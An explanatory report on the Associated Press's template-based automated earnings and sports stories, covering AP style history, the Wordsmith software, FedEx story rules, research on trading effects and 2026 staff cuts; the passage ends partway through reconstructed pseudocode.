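# Automated journalism at the Associated Press and the standardisation of machine-written news

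## News agency writing and text-generating software before 2014

Automated journalism is the use of software to write news stories from data, without a person writing each one. The best-known case is the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency that began publishing software-written stories about company earnings in July 2014 and later added sports reports. The software filled in templates that people had written, following rules set by AP editors, and so worked very differently from a chatbot. The programme is an early test case for two questions people now debate: whether anyone can tell that a machine wrote a news story, and who is responsible when the story is wrong.

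Before the software existed, the AP had spent more than a century getting its writers to sound alike. That uniformity was much of what made the programme possible.

### The AP and its members

Five New York newspapers started the AP in 1846 to share the cost of covering the Mexican-American War, according to the American Journalism Review. By 1918, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a rival agency that had been copying AP news, about 950 daily newspapers belonged. They split the yearly cost of roughly $3.5 million, and each had to gather the local news of its district and supply it only to the AP. In 1945, Justice Hugo Black wrote for the same court that AP news came from the agency's own employees, employees of member papers, and employees of foreign agencies.

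AP membership fees have changed several times. From 1985 the AP based each newspaper's fee on the paper's circulation, until the pricing change reported in Newswatch's *AP board approves new pricing structure* (2007). By 2014 the full service cost a typical big-city paper more than $1 million a year, according to Rick Edmonds of the journalism institute Poynter (2014), and a limited version cost about half as much as the full basic package. Papers traditionally had to give two years' notice before leaving.

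Accounts differ on whether the AP's members own it. Edmonds calls it a non-profit cooperative owned by its newspaper members, whose executives held a large majority of the board seats. Gary Pruitt, then its chief executive, warned newspapers in March 2014 that leaving meant giving up "your ownership stake". Five years later he wrote in an editorial, reprinted in Easton's *What is AP?*, that "No one owns AP." The two statements are consistent if ownership means a say in how the agency is run, since the AP puts its earnings back into the news report and pays no one a profit.

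Newspapers have also become a smaller part of AP's business. They supplied about 30 percent of its revenue at the end of 2006. By April 2026, US newspaper groups supplied less than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AP plans staff cuts, restructuring amid broader business shift* (2026). Bauder and Lichtenberg (2026) report in *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* that broadcast, digital and technology companies now dominate the customer list. In 2014, newspaper and online customers still brought in 34 percent of revenue, according to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, and many of them wanted news about companies in their own towns.

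### Why a wire needs uniform wording

The AP sends out its stories over the wire, a feed that once ran through telegraph lines and now runs through computers. In 2019 it carried about 2,000 text stories a day. Editors at many papers run the same text alongside their own reporters' work, and none of them wants to convert the spellings and abbreviations first. Richard Nilsen, a newspaper writer who preferred "grey" to "gray", recalls complaining about the AP's rules to the head of the copy desk, who replied that they existed to keep the two spellings from appearing side by side on one page, not to define correct English.

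There was also a mechanical reason. In the early 1950s the AP opened a circuit from Charlotte, North Carolina, that carried typesetting codes as well as text. When an operator punched in a story, machines in seven Southern newspaper offices produced perforated tape, which editors fed straight into their typesetting machines. Time's *Small Town Revolution* put the whole process at under five minutes for a 250-word story. Two years later, more than 900 of the country's 1,786 daily papers were setting agency news this way, according to Time's *The TTS Revolution*. A paper that used the tape also adopted the agency's spelling, capitalisation and line lengths. Teletypesetter Corporation's *Specification TS-512* (1951) required every paper on the network to use the same column width and follow the style that the press associations chose.

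The AP developed its rulebook around these machines. Its early style guides were largely manuals for consistent transmission, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and the AP did not call one a "stylebook" until 1953. In 1970, nine of the book's 52 pages still dealt with tape copy and filing practices. "AP style" now means the agency's written rules on wording, figures and story structure, some of which it sells to the public as the *AP Stylebook*. Anyone who later wanted to program a computer to write like the AP could start from an unusually complete set of instructions.

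### The vocabulary of results

Two kinds of record matter most for what follows, one from business and one from sport.

A company publishes its results for a quarter or a year in an earnings release. Investors usually look first at earnings per share, the company's profit for the period divided by its number of shares. They compare it with the consensus estimate, the average of analysts' forecasts. A company can report a record profit and still disappoint investors if its share price already reflected expectations of a higher one.

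*Guide to Automated Journalism* (Graefe, 2016) reprints an automated AP story from January 2015 that has all of these. Apple reported a quarterly profit of $18.02 billion, or $3.06 a share, which implies about 5.9 billion shares. Analysts had forecast $2.60 a share on average, so Apple beat the estimate by 46 cents. The headline was about Apple beating the estimate.

A box score is a table that summarises a game. In baseball, it gives the runs scored in each inning and each player's figures, such as times at bat and hits.

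Both are structured data, meaning information in fixed fields. Apple's profit is always in the same place under the same label, so a program can find it without interpreting a paragraph.

### Templates and language models

Natural language generation is the general name for producing sentences by software. The systems of this period did it with templates, which are pre-written passages with blanks to fill and alternatives to choose between. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, works differently: it learns from a very large body of text and composes its wording piece by piece, with no fixed passage to fill in. An invented example shows what follows from that. Suppose this line of data arrives about an imaginary company:

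> Harlow Tool | second quarter | net income $12.4 million | earnings per share $0.62 | consensus estimate $0.55

Someone has already written the template:

> [Company] reported [quarter] net income of [net income], or [earnings per share] a share. The results [beat / matched / missed] the average analyst estimate of [consensus estimate].

The software copies the figures into the blanks. For the verb it subtracts the estimate from the earnings per share and picks "beat" if the answer is above zero, "matched" if it is zero and "missed" if it is below. Here the answer is seven cents, so the story comes out as:

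> Harlow Tool reported second-quarter net income of $12.4 million, or 62 cents a share. The results beat the average analyst estimate of 55 cents.

A language model with the same line of data might produce this:

> Harlow Tool topped Wall Street forecasts in the second quarter, earning $12.4 million, or 62 cents a share, as strong demand for cordless drills lifted sales.

It reads better, but the data contains nothing about drills. Earnings stories very often give a reason at that point in the sentence, so a model trained on thousands of them is likely to supply one. The reason might be true, but nobody could tell from the line of data.

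The template cannot make a claim about drills, because nobody wrote a clause about them. It also cannot do anything else its author failed to foresee. If Harlow made its profit by selling a factory, the story will not mention the factory. If Harlow lost money and the author forgot to write a version for losses, the software will report a net income of minus $12.4 million. A template does not protect against bad data either. If someone types $6.20 instead of $0.62, the software will produce a fluent story that states the wrong figure as fact. But mistakes are easier to trace with a template, since each must come from a field in the data or from a rule or phrase that a person wrote. A language model can make a mistake in any clause of any story.

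Before 2014, systems that learned from examples what an earnings story looks like were rare outside research, so newsrooms had little choice but to use software that relied on explicitly defined models. Even in 2015, when Nieman Reports compared the two leading commercial products, editors still had to build those models themselves.

### Forerunners

Weather forecasters automated their writing decades before journalists did. Graefe traces automated news back almost half a century, to a program that took the output of forecasting models, ranked the values by importance and described them using about eighty pre-written phrases. Its author hoped it would free meteorologists for more challenging work, an argument newspaper editors made about their own staff more than forty years later. Financial news services also automated early, for speed. "You can't compete if you don't automate," Reginald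 Chua of Thomson Reuters told Graefe. Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg extracted key figures from company press releases and inserted them into templates to make alerts for their clients.

Automated writing of full stories, as opposed to alerts, began in American sport. Robbie Allen, an engineer at the network-equipment maker Cisco, founded StatSheet in Durham, North Carolina, in 2007 as a site for sports statistics. By 2010 it ran a separate website for each of the 345 college basketball teams in the top division, with previews and match reports written by software. The company renamed itself Automated Insights in 2011, as it moved into subjects such as finance and real estate. The AP adopted its software in 2014.

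Its main competitor began as StatsMonkey, a student project at Northwestern University that wrote recaps of baseball games. In January 2010 the project's developers founded a company, Narrative Science, to sell the technology. Baseball suited the software because statisticians had already built models that recalculate each team's chance of winning after every play. Software can use these models to identify the plays that mattered most. If one home run lifts a team's chance from 30 percent to 85 percent, it is very probably the turning point and belongs near the top of the recap.

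According to Graefe, such software generally collects the data, uses statistics to pick out unusual or decisive events, ranks them by importance and arranges them into a narrative according to preset rules. People have to supply all the knowledge of the game, even the fact that runs rather than hits decide the winner.

The *Los Angeles Times* built simpler tools of its own. In January 2007 it started the Homicide Report, a blog that aimed to record every killing in Los Angeles County. The printed paper covered only about a tenth of the nearly 1,000 a year, generally the most sensational ones. The staff could not keep up, and the paper suspended the blog in November 2008. It returned in January 2010 with structured data from the county coroner, including the date, place, age, and race or ethnicity for each death. Code by Ken Schwencke turned each record into a short item. Schwencke called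 the code "embarrassingly simple", but it allowed the blog to cover every case. Crime reporters used the items as leads when choosing which deaths to look into further.

Schwencke's second system, Quakebot, went into service in 2011. When the US Geological Survey sent out an alert for an earthquake of magnitude 3.0 or more, Quakebot wrote a brief story and saved it as a draft for a staff member to check and publish. In March 2014 Schwencke felt a tremor at 6:27 in the morning, found the draft and published it by 6:30, before any other outlet had the story. In May 2015 sensors in northern California picked up large earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the Survey wrongly reported them as three separate Californian earthquakes. Quakebot followed its rules and wrote three stories. The only human check was one editor, who could publish with a single click and published all three.

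The AP had been automating much of its sports agate, the tables of scores and statistics that newspapers print in very small type, "for several years" before 2014, managing editor Lou Ferrara told Colford in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*. The data came from STATS, a sports statistics company in which the AP held a stake until it agreed to sell in May 2014, according to Poynter (2014). Automated prose followed in the 2013 football season, when Automated Insights generated short descriptions of players' performances for a weekly ranking of professional players on a website that the AP hosted for newspapers.

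### Why finance and sport came first

Finance, sport and weather are obvious subjects for automated news because of their data. Graefe's test for whether automation can work is whether the information would fit in a spreadsheet, and all three pass easily. They also have companies or agencies responsible for keeping the figures accurate. Newspapers had printed share prices and box scores as tables for generations before software was used to turn such tables into sentences.

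Text-generating software needs editorial decisions as well as data, as the investigative news organisation ProPublica found in 2013 when it used Narrative Science's software to write profiles of 52,000 American schools. The data was excellent, because ProPublica's staff had already spent months correcting and interpreting it. But there was no standard school profile, so the editors had to decide what one should contain, and in particular which other school to compare each school with. They compared schools only within the same district or state, because economic and policy conditions differ too much over longer distances for a fair comparison. Most of the first drafts still had errors, usually a figure in the wrong part of the story.

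Earnings stories and game recaps followed set formats long before software wrote them. Sports desks reported who won, by how much, and who made the difference, in roughly that order. Earnings stories were more rigid still, and reporters filled in templates by hand. A case study by Best Practice AI quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who describes the work as taking numbers off a press release early in the morning and "copying them into a pre-written outline" as fast as possible, so that traders could act on them.

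## The launch of automated earnings stories in 2014 and what it changed

On 30 June 2014 the AP told its customers that software would eventually write most of its earnings stories about American companies. Its reporters had been producing about 300 of these stories each quarter. Lou Ferrara, the managing editor in charge of business news, said in Colford's announcement that the new system could supply up to 4,400, each 150 to 300 words long. The first ones went out in July. They covered companies such as General Electric, Honeywell and the toymaker Hasbro, according to Poynter (2015).

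### Who did what

Three organisations shared the work. Zacks Investment Research, which collects company results and analysts' forecasts, supplied the figures. Its analysts went through press releases, share prices and filings with the US financial regulator to build a feed of the data the AP had asked for, according to Nieman Reports. Automated Insights ran Wordsmith, its template-based writing software, which turned each set of figures into a story within seconds. The AP decided what a story should contain and sent the finished stories out on its wire.

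People still read the press releases, but they worked for Zacks instead of the AP. The software took over the arithmetic and the writing.

The AP also bought a stake in its supplier, Automated Insights, in 2014 by joining a funding round that VentureBeat put at $5.5 million. The company had by then raised about $10.8 million, according to The Baron's *How robots will write earnings stories for the AP*, and its other investors included Samsung and Steve Case, the former head of AOL. The stake gave the AP a financial interest in Automated Insights, which matters because nearly all the early reports of success came from one of the two partners. Poynter's January 2015 figures, for instance, came from an Automated Insights press release in which Ferrara described the AP's customers as "thrilled".

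At first, editors read every story before publication. That ended in October 2014, when stories "went out to the wire without human intervention", Philana Patterson, the assistant business editor who oversaw the project, told The Verge (quoted in Climateer Investing, 2015). Ferrara had told Poynter (2014) that he hoped to publish stories without human review by the end of the year.

### Why the AP wanted it

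Ferrara publicly explained the change as a way to free up reporters' time. "What I'm trying to get out of is the data processing business," he told Poynter. The change affected several dozen reporters, because almost every business beat, from airlines to energy, includes companies that report results each quarter. The reporters disliked the work. *Why the AP uses software to write earnings stories* (Roush, 2015) quotes Ferrara telling a conference that one reporter compared it to "jabbing your eyes out on a daily basis". They also did their calculations by hand on deadline, which left many chances for error.

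The AP had a commercial reason, beyond saving time, for wanting to increase its earnings stories from 300 to 4,400. Its customers were largely local news outlets, and during the cutbacks of the 2000s the agency had stopped covering many of the companies that mattered to them, according to Nieman Reports. Ferrara wanted to keep these customers, many of which were losing staff of their own, though he did not expect them to bring in more money. "It's not like we're going to be growing revenue in the local markets," he said.

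The cereal maker Kellogg is one of the most important employers in Battle Creek, Michigan. The local paper, the *Battle Creek Enquirer*, based its coverage on the AP's earnings story, and its reporters added whatever was likely to affect the town. Ferrara hoped other papers would do the same with nearby companies. He conceded that many of the automated stories would be formulaic, but thought three paragraphs about a company were better than none.

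Kellogg is big enough that the AP might well have covered it anyway. Automation made a bigger difference for companies the AP had never covered. They made up 57 percent of the companies with automated stories in late 2015, according to Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016). By then the AP had extended the service to public companies worth more than $75 million and to some Canadian and European firms. Many of these had been too small for the AP to cover even before the cutbacks.

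### How many stories

The AP planned to reach 4,400 stories a quarter by the end of 2014. In January 2015 it was producing about 3,000, still ten times as many as its reporters had written.

The published figures differ. The AP put its handwritten output at about 300 stories a quarter, while IR Impact's *Automated earnings coverage leads to trading volume increase, says report* (2017) put it at around 400. The gap is wider in June 2015, when Ferrara gave the current output as 3,700 and, within days, CNNMoney's *Robots write thousands of news stories a year, but not this one* (2015) gave it as "nearly 5,000". Ferrara ran the programme, and Nieman Reports published a number close to Ferrara's later that year, so CNNMoney's figure was probably a projection or a mistake.

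| Date | Stories per quarter | Plan or result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2014 | about 300 | result, written by hand | Colford |
| June 2014 | up to 4,400 | plan | Colford |
| January 2015 | 3,000 | result | Poynter |
| Early June 2015 | 3,700 | result | Roush |
| Mid-June 2015 | nearly 5,000 | given as a result, but doubtful | CNNMoney |
| Second half of 2015 | about 3,500 | result | Nieman Reports |
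| Second half of 2015 | more than 4,500 by the end of the year | plan | Nieman Reports |
| Late 2015 | more than 4,000 | result | Nieman Lab |
| January 2017 | nearly 5,000 | result | IR Impact |

The drop from 3,700 to 3,500 may just be rounding, or fewer of the companies may have reported that quarter. Either way, the AP took about a year longer than planned to get near its original target.

In 2016 Jim Kennedy, the AP's head of strategy, told Nieman Lab that the agency aimed to automate 80 percent of its content production by 2020. He called the goal "more aspirational than real", and a spokeswoman later acknowledged that it was probably unrealistic.

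### Reporters' time

The AP estimated that automation had freed 20 percent of staff time. People have repeated the figure ever since, but sources differ on which staff time it covers. In White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an AP post from early 2015, Patterson spoke of 20 percent of the time staff had spent producing earnings reports. Ferrara gave Nieman Reports an estimate of 20 percent of all the business desk's staff time, which would be a good deal more. Roush's article gives the figure as 20 percent of staff time at the AP, which would include staff outside the business desk.

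Ferrara's version for Nieman Reports is the most plausible. The *Associated Press customer case study*, a marketing document for Automated Insights, equates the saving with roughly three full-time jobs. That would be 20 percent of a staff of fifteen, which is consistent with the "more than a dozen" people Patterson managed on the business news desk.

Automation multiplied the AP's output of earnings stories by ten but saved only three jobs' worth of time, partly because journalists kept working on the big companies. In 2015, AP staff always added reporting to the stories on 80 companies, and editors reviewed the stories on another 220 and sometimes added to them. The total of 300 was about the number of earnings stories the AP had been writing by hand. The software spared staff from typing up the numbers for these companies, but journalists still had to listen to executives, such as Apple's,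 and work out what the numbers meant. Automating the other 3,000 or more stories saved no time because nobody had been writing them.

Some of the freed time went into longer reporting. Lisa Gibbs, the business desk's editor, gave the example of Matthew Perrone, who covered the US Food and Drug Administration and was able to travel to stem cell clinics for a story on how little oversight they received. Ferrara's own list of things to concentrate on was more mixed, and included the news desk, social media, material sent in by the public and "what's going viral".

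### Jobs, and the cuts of 2026

Ferrara said in the June 2014 announcement that the AP was not eliminating jobs to automate earnings stories. The following January, both the AP and Automated Insights said that no one had lost a job because of the software. This is plausible because most of the automated stories were about companies that no AP reporter had been covering. But the statements covered only the project's first months, and they came from the two partners.

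In April 2026 the AP announced a restructuring that would shift money towards video and national coverage, with most of the job losses among reporters and editors in certain local bureaus, according to Media Confidential's *The Associated Press Pivots* (2026). The AP offered buyouts to more than 120 US journalists, about 40 of whom accepted, and laid off 20 more people on 15 May, according to figures from the journalists' union, the News Media Guild, reported in Media Confidential's *AP Lays Off 20 U.S. Journalists in Restructuring* (2026). The AP said it aimed to cut its global staff by less than 5 percent.

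The AP attributed the cuts to changes in its customer base. Over four years, its revenue from newspapers had fallen by 25 percent, while its revenue from technology companies had tripled. Two big newspaper chains, Gannett and McClatchy, had dropped the service in 2024. A spokesman said the AP was matching its operations to what its top customers needed. The union's acting president, Kimberlee Kruesi, said the cuts showed "just how directionless AP's leadership has become", and pointed out that the agency had dismissed experienced photographers while claiming to put visual journalism first.

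More cuts followed as the AP moved production work to India. Ray (2026) reports in *AP Defends Offshoring Production Jobs to India as More Layoffs Loom* that Julie Pace, the executive editor, defended the plan in a memo to staff and acknowledged that it would probably mean further layoffs. In November the AP told the union it would eliminate eight US photo editing jobs and hire people in India to do the work. Katz (2026) reports in *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India* that the union says this breaks its contract and has asked for an arbitrator's ruling.

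None of these stated reasons involves the earnings software, and in the photo case the AP is replacing people with other people. But the cuts are relevant to the commercial case for automation. The AP had hoped automated earnings stories would help it keep newspapers as customers. Ten years after the launch, Gannett and McClatchy left anyway, citing cost. The stories may have persuaded some smaller papers to stay longer, but they were evidently not enough to keep the biggest chains.

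### What the stories did to share trading

The most careful measurement of the programme's effects comes from accounting research. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu, then at Stanford and the University of Washington, used the AP's stories to study a problem that had frustrated business scholars for more than a decade. As Simmons (2017) explains in an article for Stanford's business school, when investors trade a company's shares after it announces its results, it is hard to tell whether they are reacting to the news articles or to the results themselves. Journalists prefer to write about companies with interesting results, so heavy coverage and heavy trading would go together even if nobody read the articles.

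The AP's automation avoided this problem. The agency added thousands of companies because software had made it cheap to cover them, and their results were no more interesting than before. The stories also contained nothing new, since they used only public information and came out hours after the company's own press release. For example, a story about the snack maker Inventure Foods went out at 10:40 a.m. on 30 October 2014, more than two hours after the company's announcement. Wordsmith needed only seconds to write a story, so most of that delay presumably came from collecting the data.

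The study covers 2,268 companies from early 2012 to late 2015, according to Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*, which describes the version published in the *Review of Accounting Studies*. Simmons gives 2,433 for an earlier version. In both accounts the median company was worth $250 million, which is small for a company listed on an American stock exchange. The researchers left out 210 very prominent companies that the AP had always covered with handwritten stories. Their median value was $26.5 billion, and they were too different from the rest for a fair comparison.

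The AP began automating earnings stories in October 2014, generally with larger companies, and added more in groups over the following year. By the end of the period, about two-thirds of the companies in the study had automated stories. The researchers used companies that did not yet have the stories, or never got them, as a comparison. They measured how much trading around earnings announcements changed once a company's stories began, and subtracted the change over the same quarters at companies without them. In a hypothetical case where trading rose by 20 percent at companies with new stories and by 12 percent at the others, they would attribute the difference of 8 percentage points to the stories.

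This comparison works only if the two groups would have moved in step without the AP's automation. Nobody can observe that directly, so the researchers checked whether the groups had moved in step beforehand. They had, except for the last batch of 23 companies to join, and the results stayed much the same without that batch.

Researchers found that the automated stories raised trading volume around an earnings announcement by 11 percent on average. Nieman Lab reported an increase of about 38 percent in December 2016, based on an early draft, and Simmons reported 11 percent two months later. Neither explains the change, but this report uses 11 percent because the Foster School gives the same figure in its account of the published version. In the early draft, the effect also grew over several quarters, which would make sense if investors took a while to notice that a company now had regular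 coverage.

As deHaan pointed out to Simmons, more trading is not necessarily good. If inexperienced investors were overreacting to a few lines about earnings, the share price would just fluctuate more. The researchers therefore also looked at liquidity, meaning how easily people can buy or sell without moving the price. Someone selling a large block of shares in an obscure company may have to keep lowering the price to find enough buyers. In a deeper market, the same person can sell more shares before the price drops. The AP's stories made the market in these companies' shares deeper, with no apparent increase in volatility.

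The researchers attribute the extra trading to ordinary people investing their own money. Professional investors are wary of a sudden rise in trading, because the person on the other side of the deal may know something they don't. If the rise comes from amateurs who have just read an AP story, professionals can trade with them more freely. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to guess which trades came from small investors based on how brokers usually handle their orders. Blankespoor acknowledged, "We can't see who's reading these things."

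The stories did not affect price discovery, the process by which a share price comes to reflect new information. Professionals get the figures within seconds, so the price has mostly adjusted by the time an AP story appears.

I, Robot Journalist lists Yahoo Finance, CNBC and the *Huffington Post* among the outlets that carried the stories. The AP had built the service with local papers in mind, but much of the effect on trading probably came through national websites like these, where small investors look up their shares.

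The study is persuasive about the effect of coverage but has less to do with automation than its subject suggests, because the researchers mostly compared an automated story with no AP story at all. A reporter who wrote the same five paragraphs about Inventure Foods would presumably have had the same effect on its shares. The software mattered because the AP would never have paid a reporter to write such stories. The results may not carry over to large companies, since investors in Apple have plenty of other things to read. Although a deeper market makes trading cheaper, the small investors who bought shares after reading hours-old news did not necessarily make money from it. Nieman Lab noted that the AP cooperated with the research, though it is hard to see how that could have affected trading on the stock exchange.

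### The feed in 2026

The AP was still publishing automated earnings stories in August 2026, twelve years after the launch. Several appeared that month on the website of WTOP, a Washington news radio station. The Associated Press's *Nexstar* (2026) reports the television company's second-quarter profit as $120 million. The Associated Press's *Solv Energy Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026) covers a company in San Diego, far from the station's listeners. Both end with a line crediting Automated Insights for the story and Zacks for the data. The Associated Press's *AT&T Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026), published in July, ends with the same credit, so the feed still included large companies.

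The wording has hardly changed in a decade. Simmons reprints a Wordsmith story from November 2016 about Inventure Foods, which includes the words "On a per-share basis, the Phoenix-based company said it had a loss". The sentence about Nexstar begins "On a per-share basis, the Irving, Texas-based company said it had profit". The story about Solv Energy is just as flat, though the company's revenue was a third higher than analysts had expected. A reporter might have put that in the headline, but the automated story has the phrase "also exceeding Street forecasts".

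The August stories on WTOP's site also begin with the place name and the AP's initials twice in a row. The error could have come from the AP's feed or the station's website, but a person reading the page before publication would probably have caught it.

Another of the August stories, the Associated Press's *WidePoint* (2026), covers the sort of company the AP had in mind in 2014. WidePoint, an information technology firm in Fairfax, Virginia, made a profit of $66,000 in the quarter.

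## How rules and AP style turned figures into a story

Wordsmith could write about a company as small as WidePoint because AP editors had decided in advance how any earnings story should be written. Ferrara began testing automation in December 2012, but the system was not ready even for partly live testing until the summer of 2014, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. Five reporters worked on the project and compared the test stories with the companies' press releases.

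### Writing the rules

Philana Patterson did much of the work of telling the software how to write an earnings story. She had covered business since the mid-1990s, for local papers, Dow Jones Newswires and Bloomberg as well as the AP, and told Nieman Reports that she had written thousands of earnings stories. She had also sat on the AP committee that set reporters' guidelines for them.

Patterson started with the stories that could be written from the figures. A company makes a profit or a loss. It beats, matches or misses the consensus estimate, and it does better or worse than a year earlier. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, or 36 if revenue can also beat, match or miss its estimate. Patterson and her colleagues settled on a handful of storylines, with variations, and programmers at Automated Insights turned these into code. However many variables you think of, she said, "even then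 you might not think of every variable."

Newsroom guidance is usually too loose for a computer to follow. A reporter who knows an industry can tell when results are far from what analysts expected, but Wordsmith needed numbers, so the AP set exact ranges in which the gap between actual and expected results counted as large or small. The ranges affected the story's wording and structure, including whether the headline mentioned that a company had missed expectations.

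Nieman Reports does not give the ranges, but they would be hard to write. If any gap above 10 percent counts as large, a company that earns two cents a share when analysts expected one has beaten the estimate by a large margin, 100 percent, though the difference is a single cent. Measuring the gap in cents doesn't work well either, since ten cents is a lot for a company that earns 20 cents a share and very little for one that earns $10. Losses are even harder to handle. If analysts expect a loss of 10 cents a share and the company loses only 5, dividing the 5-cent improvement by the estimate of minus 10 cents gives minus 50 percent, and a carelessly written program would report a good result as a bad miss. Guidelines for reporters have no reason to mention this mistake because a reporter is very unlikely to make it.

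AP style was easier to convert because much of it was already exact. In an AP story about FedEx, for example, the company's home state is "Tenn." in the dateline and "Tennessee" in the text. A program can handle that by storing both versions and a rule for where each one goes. The AP also gave Wordsmith a fixed vocabulary, based on the same style guide its reporters used. Patterson wanted only plain verbs, so that readers would get the story from the numbers.

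The plain verbs were a choice, since the technology allowed livelier ones. In July 2014 the blog Newsosaur (2014) described hypothetical templates that would call a fall in revenue a dip, a slip, a tumble or a plunge, depending on its size. Wordsmith already sorted gaps by size, so it could presumably have done this. *Systems for Dynamically Generating and Presenting Narrative Content*, a patent application by Automated Insights founder Allen (2017), describes software that selects a tone before it works through a set of phrases. Graefe gives the example of a match report that is enthusiastic for the winning team's supporters and sympathetic for the losing team's, whereas the AP used one tone for everybody.

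### The FedEx story of June 2015

FedEx published its fourth-quarter results on 17 June 2015, before the stock market opened. Nieman Reports later printed the automated story about the results with nine explanatory notes, which makes it the best-documented example of how Wordsmith worked.

Analysts at Zacks took the figures from FedEx's press release and entered them in the feed. To judge from the finished story, Wordsmith needed about twenty values, including the loss, the revenue, the analysts' estimates and the number of analysts behind each estimate. Wordsmith calculated the comparisons and assembled the sentences. Joe Procopio, the chief product officer of Automated Insights, said that it could produce up to 2,000 stories a second. At that rate, it could write the AP's 3,500 stories for a quarter in under two seconds.

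Before automation, the AP aimed to publish 130 words within 15 to 20 minutes of a press release. With Wordsmith, it could publish up to 500 words as soon as one minute after the data came out.

The table goes through the FedEx story in order. Some of the rules come from the notes in Nieman Reports, and others are inferences from the wording.

| Part of the story | Figures | Rule | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
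| Headline | Loss of $895 million; adjusted earnings of $2.66 a share against an estimate of $2.70 | Give the profit or loss, and add the miss if the gap falls in the range for headlines | "falls short of forecasts" |
| Opening sentence | Loss this year, profit last year | Compare with the same quarter a year earlier | "after reporting a profit in the same period a year earlier" |
| Per-share results | Loss of $3.16; adjusted earnings of $2.66 | Give both figures if they differ | "On a per-share basis" |
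| Expectations | $2.66 against $2.70 | Below the estimate, so a miss | "did not meet Wall Street expectations" |
| Revenue | $12.11 billion against $12.39 billion | A miss, like earnings, so add "also" | "which also fell short of Street forecasts" |
| Full year | Profit of $1.05 billion, or $3.65 a share | Include in the fourth quarter | "For the year" |
| Company's forecast | $10.60 to $11.10 a share | Include if the feed has it | "expects full-year earnings in the range of" |
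| Share price | Up 5 percent since January | Compare with the Standard & Poor's 500 index | "risen roughly 5 percent" |

The story's statements about expectations come from two comparisons. FedEx earned an adjusted $2.66 a share, 4 cents (about 1.5 percent) below the estimate of $2.70. This miss produced the end of the headline and the sentence about Wall Street expectations. Revenue was $12.11 billion, $0.28 billion (about 2.3 percent) below the estimate of $12.39 billion. That miss produced the clause at the end of the revenue sentence.

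An adjusted figure leaves out items the company considers unusual. Analysts' forecasts generally leave them out too, so the software needs a rule to compare the estimate with the adjusted figure. Using the unadjusted loss of $3.16 would have turned a miss of 4 cents into one of $5.86.

A miss of 1.5 percent was enough to reach the headline, so the AP must have set its cut-off low, if it had one for misses at all. The size of the miss also depended on who collected the forecasts. Koenig (2015), an AP reporter who covered the same results, cited estimates from the data company FactSet of $2.68 a share and revenue of $12.30 billion. By those figures, FedEx missed by 0.7 percent on earnings and 1.5 percent on revenue. With a cut-off of 1 percent, the headline would have included the earnings miss using Zacks' estimate but not using FactSet's.

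The opening sentence mentions the previous year's profit without giving a figure or a percentage. That is sensible, because a percentage change means little when a profit turns into a loss. Going from a profit of $780 million to a loss of $895 million would be a fall of 215 percent. The AP's template had changed on this point. On 1 July 2014, Wile reprinted a sample story about Disney in *This Is What A News Story Written By Robots Looks Like*. The sample's headline and opening sentence both gave a 33 percent rise in net income. It also had no description of Disney's business and no company forecast. The AP added both after the launch, according to White.

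Zacks did not always have a company's forecast when it first sent the data. When more figures arrived, Wordsmith evaluated the whole set again and generated a new story, since one figure can affect several sentences. If Zacks had corrected FedEx's adjusted earnings from $2.66 to $2.76, for instance, the company would have beaten the estimate. The headline and the expectations sentence would have changed, and the revenue sentence would no longer have included the word "also".

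Customers could also change the result. Fox Business ran the same text under a shorter headline, *FedEx reports fourth-quarter loss of $895 million*, which leaves out the miss, so the AP's rule about headlines had no effect there.

### Synonyms and the word "also"

The AP allowed Wordsmith a little variety in its wording. When a company missed its estimate, the software chose at random between "misses" and "falls short of" for the headline, with "misses" more likely. It was also more likely to use "beats" than "tops", and "matches" than "meets". Nieman Reports does not give the exact odds.

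Automated Insights distinguishes between two ways in which its stories can differ. "Variability" is the difference between versions of a story written from the same data, such as the choice between "misses" and "falls short of". It comes from a random draw whose odds the customer sets, so the choice does not depend on the size of the miss, even though "falls short of" may sound gentler. "Complexity" is the difference between stories written from different data, such as the choice between "misses" and "beats", and it comes from rules. Readers cannot tell which words came from a rule and which from a draw, so editors have to make sure that the synonyms are interchangeable.

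The "also" in the revenue sentence came from a rule. Procopio explained that separate algorithms checked the flow of each sentence, each paragraph and the whole story to keep the language from becoming repetitive. The FedEx story had already reported that earnings missed expectations, so the revenue miss could follow as an aside. Later stories can be used to test what triggers the word. In Associated Press's *FedEx Fiscal Q4 Earnings Snapshot* (2023), earnings beat the estimate but revenue missed. In Associated Press's *FedEx* (2026), both beat, as they did in the automated Apple story that Graefe reprints.

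| Story | Earnings against estimate | Verb for earnings | Revenue against estimate | Wording for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, January 2015 | +17.7% | "surpassed" | +10.7% | "also exceeding" |
| FedEx, June 2015 | −1.5% | "did not meet" | −2.3% | "which also fell short of" |
| FedEx, June 2023 | +2.3% | "exceeded" | −3.5% | "which missed" |
| FedEx, June 2026 | +6.8% | "exceeded" | +3.4% | "also exceeding" |

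The word "also" appears when revenue and earnings moved in the same direction and is absent in 2023, when they moved in different directions. All four stories fit this rule, but four are too few to prove it.

The verbs are less informative. FedEx "exceeded" expectations whether it beat them by 2.3 percent or 6.8 percent. Apple beat expectations by far more and was said to have "surpassed" them, which is hardly stronger. The AP's ranges had very little visible effect on the verbs in these sentences.

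The following pseudocode was reconstructed from the published stories and the notes in Nieman Reports. It is not Automated Insights' code, and the odds are invented.

```
compare(actual, estimate):
    if actual > estimate: return BEAT
    if actual < estimate: return MISS
    return MATCH

earnings_result = compare(adjusted_eps, eps_estimate)    # 2.66 and 2.70: MISS
revenue_result  = compare(revenue, revenue_estimate)     # 12.11 and 12.39: MISS

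headline = company + " reports " + quarter + " " + profit_or_loss + " of " + amount
if gap_is_in_headline_range(adjusted_eps, eps_estimate):
    verb = weighted_choice(headline_verbs[earnings_result])
           # for MISS: "misses" 70%, "falls short of" 30%
    headline = headline + ", " + verb + " forecasts"

if net_income < 0 and net_income_a_year_ago > 0:
    add to opening sentence: ", after reporting a profit in the same period a year earlier"

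if revenue_result == earnings_result:
    link = "which also "
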